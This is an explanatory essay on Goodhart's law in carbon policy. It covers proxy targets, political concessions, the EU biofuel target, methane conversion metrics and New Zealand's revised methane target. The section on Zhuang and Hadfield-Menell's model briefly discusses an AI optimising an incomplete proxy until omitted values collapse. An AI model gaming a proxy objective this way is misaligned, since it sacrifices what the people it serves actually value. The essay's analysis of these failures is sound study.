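# Pursuing a single target through political compromise: Goodhart's law in carbon policy, public services and AI

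## What a proxy target is and how it goes wrong

A proxy target is a promise to change one number in the hope of achieving something harder to measure. Governments use such targets in climate policy, public services and economic management because a number helps them plan and helps outsiders check on them. But the link between the number and the underlying aim can weaken once people start working on the number itself. This is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

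The government of an imaginary country wants a safe climate. That is its goal, meaning what the people setting the target want, whether or not anyone can measure it. No instrument can measure how much one country has contributed to a safe climate, so the government needs a proxy, a measurable quantity to use in place of the goal. It picks net emissions, the greenhouse gases a country emits minus those it removes from the air, for instance by growing forests. Statisticians count them in tonnes of CO2-equivalent, a unit that expresses methane and other greenhouse gases as an amount of carbon dioxide. The government promises to cut net emissions from 100 million tonnes a year to 50 million. The 50 million is its target, and the 100 million is its baseline, the level from which it measures the cut. Here the baseline is a past level, but other schemes use an assumed future one.

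The total leaves out some things that matter to a safe climate. It counts a tonne of carbon in a young forest the same as a tonne left underground as coal, although the forest can burn. How long the carbon stays out of the air is an omitted value, meaning something that matters to the goal but isn't measured by the proxy. How much harm the omission does depends on optimisation pressure, which is how hard and how skilfully people work to improve the proxy. A pledge that ministers mention once a year creates little pressure, while one backed by subsidies and fines sets thousands of firms looking for the cheapest tonne.

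*Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) gives a practical reason why people use proxies instead of measuring the goal directly. Decisions require people to rank options on a single scale, and they have to build that scale with limited time and money, so it cannot include outcomes that arrive late. Warming, for example, plays out over decades, but a minister needs a figure this year. Braganza does not conclude that societies should give up proxies. Often they can't, which is the reason to study how proxies fail.

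### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart met the problem as an adviser at the Bank of England. British banks had worked under direct credit controls more or less continuously since 1939, and by 1970 the Bank wanted to lift them. Its case rested partly on a "demand-for-money function", an equation that relates the amount of money people hold to their incomes and to interest rates. Goodhart had estimated the equation for Britain and found it quite stable. As Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?*, the Bank reasoned that if the equation stayed stable and people held less money when interest rates rose, it could control the money supply through interest rates alone, without the credit controls. The new system began in 1971. In *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), the reprint of his original paper, Goodhart called the experience of running it "troublesome and at times unhappy".

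In 1972 and 1973 bank lending and broad money, a total that includes interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain. The equation had lasted about two years. Critics blamed lax monetary policy, but Goodhart thought the change of rules explained much of the growth. Once the controls had gone, banks competed for deposits by offering better interest, until some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed. The equation for narrow money kept working. He then noticed that the equations had also become unreliable in most developed countries, and that the worst failure was almost always in the equation for whichever measure of money the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

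At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a joke. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person history of the phrase, he says that it rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He also concedes that the oil shock and property boom of those years would have disturbed the equations anyway, which leaves, on his account, the question of why the chosen measures broke down worst. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one turbulent period, well before the British monetary targets of the 1980s, and is thinner than readers might expect from the law's later fame.

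Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, reached a related idea, apparently earlier, while studying the statistics that governments use to judge their own programmes. The more people use a social indicator for decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more apt "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) quote the passage in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, which supplies the standard classification of these failures. One of Campbell's examples, the share of crimes that a police force solves, shows both effects. Officers under pressure to raise the rate could distort the statistic by not recording a complaint until they had solved it. They could also offer a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed, which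 corrupts the justice system as well as the statistic.

The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The sentence appears in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), her article on the spread of national audits of teaching, research and administration in British universities. The blog post *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)* reproduces the surrounding passage, in which Strathern uses the example of examinations and goes back to a 1792 proposal that examiners mark every answer numerically. Once examiners could measure performance, institutions could set targets for it, and the more everyone came to expect a good result, the less useful the examination became for distinguishing between candidates.

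The three statements make different claims, although people quote them interchangeably. Goodhart's is about whether a policymaker can keep relying on a statistical relationship. That relationship can fail without any dishonesty. In his account of 1972 and 1973, the banks were seeking market share, and nobody was trying to improve the money figures. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) draws much the same contrast, with Goodhart describing a breakdown of inference when the rules change and Campbell describing participants who exploit the measure. Campbell also claims that the thing being measured is damaged, and that these problems grow as the measure is used more. Strathern claims only that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For the invented country, Goodhart's version implies that the past relationship between recorded emissions and a safer climate may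 fail. Campbell's implies that forestry and farming may get worse as well, and Strathern's implies only that the emissions figure no longer shows how the country is doing.

Goodhart's sentence is also false if taken literally. The economist Noah Smith, quoted in *A New Morality of Attainment*, gives the example of hand-washing. People who wash their hands spread less disease, and this remained true after governments made food workers wash theirs, because washing removes germs. Carbon targets share some of this strength because greenhouse gases warm the planet, so a real cut in them helps. But the tonnes recorded may not match the gases in the air. Explaining when regularities collapse is therefore more useful than stating that they do.

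### Four ways a proxy separates from its goal

Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a regulator facing a system with many possible states. Each state s has a true value to the regulator, G(s), and a measured value, M(s). The regulator does not know G well enough to act on it, so it allows only states where M(s) reaches some threshold c. They define a Goodhart effect as what happens when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between G and M to collapse. They distinguish four kinds, which often occur together. The carbon examples below are invented, and M is the number of tonnes saved, so higher is better.

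Regressional Goodhart needs nothing more than an inexact measure and a choice made on the strength of it. In the simplest model the measure equals the goal plus random noise:

M = G + noise

Suppose a ministry ranks several hundred projects by their estimated savings and funds the top twenty. Most of these rank high partly because they save a lot and partly because their savings were overestimated. If true savings and estimation errors are independent and follow bell curves with equal spread, a project estimated at 10,000 tonnes above the average will save, on average, only 5,000 tonnes above it. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this variant as the most fundamental because it affects every imperfect measure. It is also the mildest. The twenty projects will save less than estimated, but they should still save more than twenty drawn at random.

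Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the system outside the range in which people observed the relationship between proxy and goal. In one form, the ministry may have learned a rule that was only roughly right. Foresters measured carbon uptake on a few thousand hectares of decent soil, and the ministry applies the same rate per hectare as planting spreads to poorer land, where the actual rate gradually falls. In the other form, the relationship itself changes past some boundary. When planting reaches drained peat, the soil can lose more carbon than the trees take up. In that case, each extra hectare raises the recorded saving while adding to emissions, and more data from ordinary soil would not have revealed the problem. This second form can produce overoptimisation in the full sense, where pushing the proxy further makes the goal worse.

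In causal Goodhart the regulator does more than choose among existing states: it intervenes, and the intervention changes how measure and goal relate. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is close to climate policy already. A regulator uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, and with enough windmills the wind slows down and the model no longer applies. Nobody has to be ignorant or mistaken for this to happen. They describe three places where the intervention can fall:

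- On a common cause of measure and goal. Large plants with meters and small workshops without them both emit more when business is brisk, so the metered figure is a fair guide to the total. If the government fixes the level of output, the common cause stops varying, and the remaining ups and downs of the metered figure reveal little about the workshops.
- On a link between the two. Statisticians estimate road emissions from fuel sold at home, and the government orders its own buses to fill up across the border. Recorded emissions drop and the buses burn as much diesel as before.
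- On the measure alone. An official writes a lower number in the ledger, much as a teacher might raise a pupil's mark without teaching the pupil anything.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second actor with different goals who can affect the outcome. Sometimes this actor knows the measure and plans around it. Write the regulator's measure as M = G + X, where G is the goal and X is everything else in the measure. In the project example, X is the overestimate. A developer who profits from overestimates will look for sites with a large X and propose those, so the errors that were random in the regressional case are now concentrated at the top of the ministry's list. In other cases the regulator creates the motive by paying according to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant call these cobra effects, after a story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras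 and people began to breed them. Similarly, if a government pays landowners for every hectare they replant, some may fell healthy woods to make room.

The size of all these effects depends on how hard the proxy is optimised, which is why Manheim and Garrabrant think they are especially serious for AI systems trained on a measurable objective.

### Gaming and redefinition

Developers who hunt for overestimates and landowners who fell woods to replant them are gaming the target. They change their behaviour to improve the proxy without serving the goal, while the definition of a tonne stays the same. A target can also fail through redefinition, when the parties who have to agree to it change what it counts but keep the headline figure. This can happen even if nobody changes their behaviour.

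In the invented country, farms emit 20 million of the 100 million tonnes. The government wants to halve the total but needs the votes of a farmers' party, so it agrees to the party's demand that farm emissions stay outside the target. This exclusion is a concession, a term added to a target to win a party's consent. The counted emissions now start at 80 million tonnes and must fall to 40 million, so ministers can still announce that they will halve emissions. If farm emissions don't change, the country will end at 60 million tonnes instead of 50 million, a cut of only 40 per cent, even if nobody falsifies a figure or fells a wood.

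In the notation above, gaming moves the country to a different state s, where M(s) is better and G(s) is not. Redefinition replaces the function M with another function under the same name. Of the four variants, the closest to redefinition is the official who alters the ledger, but that official misreports a quantity whose definition has not changed, and an auditor with the original records could catch it. A redefinition leaves the records in order, so someone has to compare the old rules with the new ones to find the change. Redefinition can also move the proxy closer to the goal, for example by including a gas that the earlier rules left out.

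Goodhart came close to this point in *Goodhart's law*. He observes that authorities who have set a target often want to show that they have met it, and may change their own conduct or tolerate manipulation they can see in order to claim success. But he is describing an authority protecting an existing target, whereas the farmers' party was bargaining over what the target would be.

That bargaining does not fit the assumption behind Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants that a single regulator has a single goal G. Even the adversarial variant, which involves several actors, defines failure as a departure from one actor's goal. A coalition has no such G. One party wants lower emissions, another wants to protect farm incomes, and a third may want cheap electricity above all, so the first party would consider the exclusion of farms an error while the second would consider it a success. Braganza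 defines a societal goal as whatever a society agrees that a system should achieve, which presupposes the agreement. Manheim notes that a committee whose members hold different values may have no coherent goal to measure. The invented coalition has agreed only on a number and a set of counting rules, and its members can sign both while wanting different things from them.

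## Deciding whether one number can stand for the goal

The members of the invented coalition agreed on a number but not on what they wanted from it. A government can also make separate commitments on forests, air quality and energy bills instead of relying on a single number. The arguments for a single number are mostly about getting people to agree and holding them to it, while the arguments against are mostly about what the number leaves out, so both can be right about the same target.

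### What one number makes easier

In 2016, soon after governments adopted the Paris climate agreement, the German policy researcher Oliver Geden complained that its temperature limits could not guide anybody. He told Scientific American that a 2-degree target "diffuses responsibility". The agreement aims to keep warming well below 2°C, but no scientific formula turns that figure into a fair share for each country. Every government can therefore declare its policies consistent with the limit, and no particular country is at fault if the world misses it.

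Geden, in *This is the only climate target that really matters*, preferred another aim from the same agreement, zero emissions in the second half of the century. Under that target, every country's emissions have to peak, fall and eventually reach zero. Voters can see whether they are going up or down, and a government that plans a new coal plant has to justify it. Cities and companies can be judged the same way. Geden's precedent was the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer mainly by phasing out harmful chemicals and sets no target for the layer itself. The drawback is that emissions are a step further from a safe climate than temperature is, but a government can control its emissions and answer for them.

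The economist Martin Weitzman wanted one number for a different reason, which he gave in *Internalizing the Climate Externality*: "it is easier to negotiate one price than n quantities". When n countries negotiate emissions quotas, they have n numbers to settle, and each country wants a generous quota for itself. In *Can Negotiating a Uniform Carbon Price Help to Internalize the Global Warming Externality?*, Weitzman (2014) proposed that they negotiate a single carbon price instead, with each country keeping the revenue it collects.

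A common price also gives each country a reason to vote for deeper cuts. Suppose ten identical countries can each cut one unit of emissions at a cost of 5, and every unit cut is worth 1 to each of the ten. A country that tightens its own quota by a unit pays 5 and gets back 1. Under a common price high enough to make all ten countries cut a unit, it still pays 5 but gets back 10. Weitzman calls this incentive a "countervailing force" against free-riding, which means benefiting from other countries' cuts without making any.

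*On a World Climate Assembly and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Weitzman, 2017) develops the argument most fully, imagining an assembly where countries vote on a carbon price in proportion to their populations. When the vote is on a single scale, and each voter has one favourite price and likes others less the further they are from it, a majority will settle on the median voter's favourite. This result isn't guaranteed when people vote on several quantities at once. In the 2014 model, the winning price is close to the efficient one when the median person's benefit from further emissions cuts is close to the average benefit.

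Weitzman concedes that the claim about ease of negotiation is a "plausible behavioral conjecture", not a theorem. His evidence is largely the disappointing record of two treaties: the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set emissions limits for rich countries, and the Paris agreement, under which countries choose their own. But he also blames the lack of penalties in both treaties, so we can't tell from them how much of the trouble came from negotiating quantities.

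Two experiments have since tested the conjecture more directly. Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, put 212 people into groups of four, gave them different endowments, costs and benefits, and let them negotiate contributions to a common project. The instructions did not mention climate change. In the first version, each person committed only to their own contribution, as under the Paris Agreement. In the second, the group had to agree unanimously on a list of individual contributions, roughly what the Kyoto negotiators attempted. In the third, each person proposed a minimum contribution for all, and the lowest proposal bound everyone taking part.

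When the rules enforced agreements, average commitments under the common minimum reached 73 per cent of the level best for the group, compared with 40 per cent for individual commitments and 33 per cent for the negotiated list. Participation was similar in all three, between 82 and 88 per cent. The lists did worst mainly because only 43 per cent of the negotiations over them ended in a deal, although those deals averaged 87 per cent of the best level. This fairly directly supports the idea that bargaining over several numbers makes agreement hard.

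*A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations* (Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt, 2022) used a more realistic setting. At six universities, students representing nine countries and the European Union negotiated for a day in two parallel committees, one working on national commitments and the other on a common carbon price. Over 2030 to 2050, the price committees achieved average emissions cuts of about 20 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for the commitment committees. With only six pairs of committees, the difference between these averages was not statistically significant, though the difference for 2050 alone was. More countries also joined the price agreements (93 per cent compared with 80), partly because the delegates for Russia and Saudi Arabia offered their votes in exchange for a lower price. Countries could therefore still bargain for concessions when they were negotiating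 a single number.

Neither experiment could show whether its number was a good measure of the goal. In the laboratory, only contributions to the common project mattered, so the number had nothing to omit. The student delegates were told to take at face value a table that converted each carbon price into an emissions cut. Weitzman's argument also doesn't fully fit the carbon targets that governments usually adopt, because countries have to divide a global emissions total into national quotas to deliver it. Geden's target of zero partly avoids this problem because it is the same for every country, but the date for reaching it can differ. In his example, Sweden wanted to reach zero by 2045, and other countries had yet to choose a year.

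### A proxy for a proxy

The geographer Mike Hulme thinks the simplicity of a zero target is part of the danger. Net zero means that removals from the air balance any remaining emissions. In *The dangerous obsession with net-zero*, Hulme calls it a "double-proxy" for human and ecological welfare, because net emissions stand in for global temperature, which itself stands in for welfare.

Each step can fail separately. Two countries with the same net emissions can differ in how securely they store the carbon they claim to have removed, and poor people can fare better or worse in a heatwave at the same average global temperature. Hulme also describes how the second proxy grew out of the first. Around the end of the 2000s, scientists came to see total carbon dioxide emissions over time as the main influence on future temperature, which let them calculate how much humanity could still emit before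 passing a given limit. Once people thought of this amount as a budget that might run out, technologies for removing carbon from the air looked much more attractive because they seemed to enlarge the budget.

In his earlier essay, *Morality by numbers*, Hulme (2019) challenges the unit of account. He opens with CheatNeutral, a 2007 spoof website that offered to offset a customer's infidelity by paying someone else to stay faithful. The joke depends on treating two acts as interchangeable because one number describes both. Hulme takes a more serious version from Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, who objected in 1991 to an American report that did not separate the "survival emissions" of the poor from the "luxury emissions" of the rich. He also gives the example of managing India's forests for their carbon, which plays down biodiversity and the people who live in the forests and depend on products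 other than timber.

Moreno (2016) argues in *Beyond Paris* that what people measure "is always a political choice" and favours some interests and approaches over others. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Carbon Metrics* asks whether climate change is more urgent than the loss of biodiversity, the decline of farm soils or the depletion of fresh water, and whether anyone can consider these problems separately. A minister who makes carbon the only environmental target has in practice answered yes to both questions, perhaps without noticing.

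The critics' case is weaker when they propose a replacement. Hulme recommends moral reasoning based on shared stories, with Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment as one model. That may give people better reasons to care about the climate, but voters couldn't use it to check whether the government had done less than it promised, as Geden wanted them to be able to do with a target of zero. Hulme would keep carbon metrics as a complement to wider judgement, so the disagreement is partly about how much weight to give the number. Zero has also turned out to be less precise than Geden had hoped. In *Net-zero emissions targets are vague*, Rogelj, Geden and colleagues (2021) asked countries and companies for fair, rigorous and transparent plans.

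### Europe's biofuel target

In 2009 the European Union required every member state to get at least 10 per cent of its transport energy from renewable sources by 2020. The target had the virtues that Geden looks for, since it applied to each country separately and officials could check it against fuel sales. The easiest way to comply was to blend fuel made from crops into petrol and diesel, and palm oil was one of the cheapest vegetable oils.

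As safeguards, the law counted a biofuel only if it saved at least 35 per cent of the emissions of the fossil fuel it replaced and its crop was not grown on land cleared of forest after January 2008. But both tests applied only to the land that supplied the fuel. A plantation that was already old in 2008 could sell its oil to European refiners instead of food manufacturers, and somebody else could then clear forest to supply those manufacturers. Economists call this indirect land-use change, and the calculation of the 35 per cent saving left it out.

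Clearing forest releases carbon stored in trees and soil, but the calculation ignored this release when the clearing happened on somebody else's land. A litre of palm biodiesel could therefore count in full towards a country's target while adding more greenhouse gas to the air than the diesel it replaced. It is hard to establish how often this happened, because nobody can tell which cleared hectares would still be forest if European drivers had burned ordinary diesel.

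The European Union responded in 2015 by limiting the contribution of food-crop fuels to 7 per cent of transport energy. In 2018 it decided to freeze the contribution of the fuels with the highest risk of indirect land-use change and to phase it out by 2030. Its 2019 rules put only palm oil in that class. Officials could check compliance using each year's fuel statistics, but these did not record forest cleared to replace the oil diverted to fuel.

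The case only partly supports the critics. A fuller carbon account would include emissions from cleared forests and so reveal much of this kind of failure, which is a reason to measure carbon better. But even a perfect carbon account would leave out the animals and people who lose a forest, and Hulme's objection to the unit itself applies to that omission.

### When optimisation sacrifices whatever the number omits

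Palm oil is only one case, and the damage could have been bad luck. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) tried to work out when such damage is inevitable. In their model, a robot acts on a human's behalf but optimises a simpler objective than what the human wants. The mathematics doesn't require a robot, so the model also fits a government and its energy companies.

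A state of the world is a list of L quantities, s = (s₁, …, s_L), called attributes. The human's true utility U(s) rises with every attribute. The proxy includes only J of the attributes, where J < L, and rises with each of those. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if the resources it requires are within budget, written C(s) ≤ 0, and raising any attribute requires more resources. Each attribute also has a floor below which it cannot fall.

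Their first theorem is that if the optimiser settles at a state that maximises the proxy, every omitted attribute has fallen to its floor. To see why, suppose an omitted attribute were still above its floor. The optimiser could lower it slightly without changing the proxy, then spend the freed budget on an attribute the proxy includes. The proxy would rise, so the optimiser could not have been at the maximum.

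Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. They use the first two as the proxy, since community well-being in particular is extremely hard to measure. In the simulation, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. It ends below its starting level whichever two of the four attributes the designers pick.

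An example with two attributes makes the steps easier to follow. It comes from the philosopher Sven Neth, who examined the model in 2026. The world has two good things, x and y, and their true value is x + y. Neither can go below zero, and together they have to satisfy

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Each further unit of x uses twice as much of the budget of 20 as the one before, and the same is true of y. The best plan is to split the budget equally. Then 2^x = 10, so x and y are both about 3.32 and the total is 6.64. If the proxy is x alone, the optimiser pushes y to zero, where it still uses 1 of the 20. That leaves 2^x = 19, so x and the total are both about 4.25.

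Suppose the world starts at (3, 3), with a total of 6. This uses only 16 of the budget of 20, so an optimiser that uses the spare budget first can raise x to about 3.58 without changing y, and the total rises to 6.58. After that, it can raise x only by lowering y. Raising x by the last 0.66 reduces y from 3 to 0, and the total falls to 4.25. This is overoptimisation, because the proxy, x, improves throughout while the goal, the total, rises and then falls.

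The floor at zero limits the damage. If y could fall to −10, the optimiser would push it there to free enough budget to raise x from 4.25 to 4.32, and the total would drop to about −5.7. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem generalises this using a condition called compactness. The condition is that, for every level of utility u, the set of states that are within budget and worth at least u is closed and bounded. Roughly, anyone who keeps moving the world in one direction will eventually reach states that are either unaffordable or worse than u. Compactness holds if and only if, for any level of utility, however low, any incomplete proxy and any attribute the proxy omits, optimising the proxy will eventually bring true utility down to that level or below it, provided the attribute's floor is low enough.

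### Neth's objections and two other conditions

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the first theorem but argues that compactness is the wrong condition to pair with it, partly because it is too weak. The second theorem describes what would happen if floors were low enough, and in a particular case they may not be. If the example starts at (2, 2), with a total of 4, compactness holds and maximising x still sacrifices all of y, but the total rises to 4.25, so the world is slightly better off.

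Compactness is also too strong. It fails whenever utility has a lower bound, because every feasible state then has at least that much utility, and the set of feasible states is unbounded if the floors are ignored. Neth rescales utility in the example to lie between 0 and 1 without changing how it ranks outcomes. Compactness then no longer holds, but the optimiser still reaches the same bad state. So compactness can't explain the bad result, because it can change while the outcomes and their ranking stay the same.

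Neth proposes two conditions in its place. One, Minimal Balance, holds if at least one omitted attribute is above its floor in every state that is best overall. Maximising the proxy drives all the omitted attributes to their floors, so it cannot lead to a best state when this condition holds. The example satisfies the condition because y is 3.32 at the best point. The result is modest because few policies reach the best possible state anyway.

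Actual Balance holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. Maximising the proxy will then eventually leave people worse off than doing nothing would have. In the example, no state with y at zero is worth more than 4.25, so Actual Balance holds for a start at (3, 3), worth 6, and fails for a start at (2, 2), worth 4.

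Neth defends Minimal Balance by comparing attributes to people bargaining over fixed resources. The true optimum is the best settlement for all of them, while the proxy's optimum is the best settlement for only those who take part in the negotiation. Minimal Balance then means that the best settlement for everyone would give at least one absent person something. The analogy is nearly literal in a coalition, where a farmers' party does bargain for farm incomes, but forest dwellers in another country take no part, however much their forest matters to the outcome.

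The new conditions also require less agreement about value. Compactness requires a numerical scale of utility, Actual Balance requires only a ranking of outcomes, and Minimal Balance requires only a best outcome. The parties in a coalition may not agree even on a best outcome, but each can test Actual Balance against its own ranking. The test is whether getting the best possible score on the target but losing all of something the target omits would be worse than the present situation. For food or fresh water, nearly everyone would say yes.

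That ease is also a weakness because, given the first theorem, Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion that the optimiser ends up somewhere worse than where it began. Neth supports the condition by arguing that the world is already "somewhat well-rounded" and that there is some reason for the way things are. This is plausible for food, but less so for a country whose present arrangements are causing the harm. The condition is most useful as a question to ask about a proposed target.

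Neth also gives two ways to measure the damage. Ideal proxy loss is the true value of the best state minus the true value of the state that maximises the proxy, which in the example is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4. Finding out what people really value and pursuing it directly is worthwhile if doing so sacrifices less value than that. Actual proxy loss replaces the best state with the starting state. It is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain, from (2, 2). A government whose country resembles the second case could reasonably adopt the crude target and accept that it will miss a better outcome.

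All of this concerns the long run, and the first theorem doesn't show how quickly the omitted attributes fall. Some of Neth's suggested remedies, such as stopping when things get worse, depend on someone noticing in time. The model also leaves out uncertainty and strategic behaviour, so it doesn't cover the rare but enormous measurement errors that can matter for AI systems.

More fundamentally, optimisers may have less freedom than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume. In their model, optimisers can adjust each attribute separately, subject only to the budget and the floors. But many of the things people value rise and fall together, at least across the outcomes that are easy to reach. Closing a coal plant reduces both carbon dioxide and soot, and it would be difficult to cut the carbon dioxide without also cutting the soot. Governments choose from a limited list of actions, and each action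 changes many attributes at once. An incomplete proxy may therefore be safe enough for an optimiser of a given skill, but the margin for error shrinks as the optimiser gets better at separating things that used to move together.

A related complaint is that the model assumes the conflict from the start. Cost rises with every attribute, so more of one must eventually mean less of another, which isn't always true in practice. The theorems therefore apply only if the counted and omitted things compete, and anyone applying them to a policy still has to show that they do. They could compete in the case of palm oil, because although burning less fossil diesel need not have harmed any forest, the target made vegetable oil valuable as fuel, and one way to grow more of it was to clear trees.

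### What a concession does to the example

Neth's example includes no one who could object. As a hypothetical extension of it, suppose a coalition governs the two-attribute world, where x is emissions cuts, y is farm incomes, and the target covers only x.

The farmers' party refuses to sign unless y stays at 2 or more. That reserves 4 of the budget and leaves 16 for x, so x can reach 4. The total is 6, compared with 4.25 if the coalition had maximised x without the party's condition. The concession reduces emissions cuts by a quarter of a unit and preserves two units of y, which the target omits.

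The coalition now writes x ≥ 4 into law, and the party asks for a further concession that lets the country count one carbon credit as a unit of x, even though the credit has no real cut behind it. (Real carbon credits vary, and an entirely empty one is the extreme case.) Recorded x is 4 and real x is 3. If the government puts what it saves into farms, y can rise to 3.58, for a total of 6.58. The empty credit has improved the outcome because 4 was too high a target for a country that values x and y equally.

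People who set a carbon target may well care more about emissions than that. If x counts three times as much as y, the value of an outcome is 3x + y. The deal without the credit is then worth 14, within 0.05 of the best possible result. The credit lowers it to 12.6, slightly less than the country would get by maximising x and giving farms no protection.

| Outcome | Real x | Real y | x + y | 3x + y |
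|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at (3, 3) | 3 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Maximise x alone | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | 12.7 |
| Maximise x, keeping y ≥ 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| Record x = 4 with an empty credit, spend the savings on y | 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 | 12.6 |
| Record x = 4 with an empty credit, spend nothing more on y | 3 | 2 | 5 | 11 |

The credit does harm whenever x counts more than about 1.6 times as much as y. A compromise can therefore protect a value the target omits and still undermine the target's purpose. Two parties who weight x and y differently will disagree about whether it did, even though both cite the same recorded x of 4. The target doesn't require the government to pass the savings on to the farms. The last row shows the result if it doesn't, which is worse than the deal without the credit on either weighting.

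## Defining what counts as a tonne of carbon

The empty credit in that example let officials record an emissions cut that nobody had made. Most counting rules are less blatant, and many have good science behind them. Anyone who sets a carbon target has to decide how to convert other gases into carbon dioxide equivalent, how much of a forest's growth to credit to the country that owns it, which emissions to include in the baseline and where to record the carbon from burnt wood. These decisions can change a national total by millions of tonnes even if nobody changes what they burn, graze or fell.

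### Converting methane into carbon dioxide

Cattle and sheep belch methane, which traps far more heat than the same weight of carbon dioxide but breaks down within about 12 years. Carbon dioxide builds up, and much of it stays in the air for centuries. No single rate for converting methane into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide can therefore suit every purpose.

The usual conversion rate is GWP100 (global warming potential over 100 years). It is the heat a tonne of a gas traps in the century after its release, divided by the heat a tonne of carbon dioxide traps over the same period. Methane's GWP100 is about 28. Governments have to use GWP100 when they report their total emissions under the Paris Agreement, as the Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *What is a Global Warming Potential?* explains. A herd that emits 1 million tonnes of methane a year therefore counts as emitting about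 28 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year, whether the herd is growing or shrinking.

GWP100 gives the herd the same score as a power station that emits 28 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, but the two affect temperature differently. If the herd stays the same size for decades, its new methane roughly replaces the methane that breaks down, so the warming it causes stays roughly level. The power station adds to the stock of carbon dioxide in the air every year, so the warming it causes keeps growing.

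In 2018 the climate scientist Myles Allen and colleagues proposed an alternative called GWP*, which treats a lasting change in the rate of methane emissions like a one-off release of carbon dioxide. Smith, Cain and Allen (2021), in *Further improvement of warming-equivalent emissions calculation*, gave the revised formula:

E*(t) = 4.53 × E(t) − 4.25 × E(t − 20)

Here E(t) is this year's methane, converted at the usual rate of 28, and E(t − 20) is the figure from 20 years ago. The two coefficients come from a longer expression:

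E* = g × [(1 − s) × (H/Δt) × ΔE + s × E]

ΔE is the change in emissions over the past Δt = 20 years, and H is the 100-year horizon of GWP100. The weight s, set at 0.25, accounts for the small amount of extra warming that steady emissions still cause. The factor g, about 1.13, scales the result to match the heat that carbon dioxide traps in standard climate calculations. The change in emissions has a weight of 1.13 × 0.75 × 5, or about 4.25, and the current level adds 0.28, so current emissions have a total weight of 4.53.

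The table applies both methods to four herds, with the results in millions of tonnes a year.

| Methane 20 years ago | Methane now | GWP100 | GWP* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 28 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 25 | −5 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 31 | 21 |
| 0 | 1 | 28 | 127 |

Under GWP*, the herd that has cut its methane by a tenth counts as removing 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, although it still emits 0.9 million tonnes of methane. It counts as a removal because the warming it causes is falling, as it would if somebody took carbon dioxide out of the air. A herd's emissions count as zero once its methane has fallen by about 6 per cent in 20 years, but the herd still keeps the planet warmer than it would be with no herd.

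The last row shows that countries with old herds gain. A country that builds up a herd from nothing is assigned 127 million tonnes a year over the first two decades, while a country with an equally large old herd is assigned 8 million, because the old herd caused its warming before the 20-year window began.

Methane still matters under GWP*. If the steady herd disappeared, its entry would fall from 8 million to −119 million tonnes a year for the next 20 years, a far larger drop than the 28 million tonnes under GWP100. The leniency comes from treating zero on this scale as the target. A farmer can then stop at a cut of 6 per cent and call the herd neutral, and the formula does not determine whether the farmer should have cut more.

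### The disputes in New Zealand and Ireland

New Zealand and Ireland have more at stake than most rich countries because they have large livestock industries. New Zealand avoids the exchange rate between methane and carbon dioxide by setting separate targets. The targets it adopted in 2019 were net zero by 2050 for long-lived gases and a cut of 24 to 47 per cent from 2017 levels in biogenic methane, which comes from livestock and waste, according to the law firm briefing *Government reduces 2050 methane emissions target*.

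The governing National Party's coalition agreement with the smaller ACT Party then led to a review of the methane target. According to the Ministry for the Environment's *Government response to the Climate Change Commission 2050 target review*, an independent panel of scientists examined whether the target was consistent with a principle of "no additional warming". The panel had to work out what the principle implied. Whether New Zealand should aim only to stop adding warming was a political question, and the coalition partners had largely framed the answer before the scientists began. The Climate Change Commission, an independent adviser to the government, recommended a tougher target range of at least 35 to 47 per cent.

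In October 2025 the government chose 14 to 24 per cent instead. Parliament passed the change in December through the *Climate Change Response (2050 Target and Other Matters) Amendment Act 2025*, which took effect on the 17th. For every million tonnes of methane that New Zealand emitted in 2017, the minimum cut fell from 240,000 tonnes to 140,000, a difference of 2.8 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year at the GWP100 rate. The Ministry for the Environment kept the 2030 methane target and the net-zero target for long-lived gases. The Act also requires ministers to consider protecting food production when they set emissions budgets, according to RMLA's *New methane target set in Parliament*.

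The government called a 47 per cent cut "unrealistic" and warned of higher food production costs, according to the Science Media Centre's *NZ's new targets to manage its methane emissions*. It also dropped plans to tax farm methane. Farmers' leader Wayne Langford told Just Food that the new range matches research on what farmers must do to stop adding to warming, and that a tax would have moved production to less efficient countries. A critic in InfrastructureNews' *Spinning the justification* (2025) pointed out that the government was also paying to speed up methane-cutting technology, which seemed a better reason to keep the old target than to weaken it.

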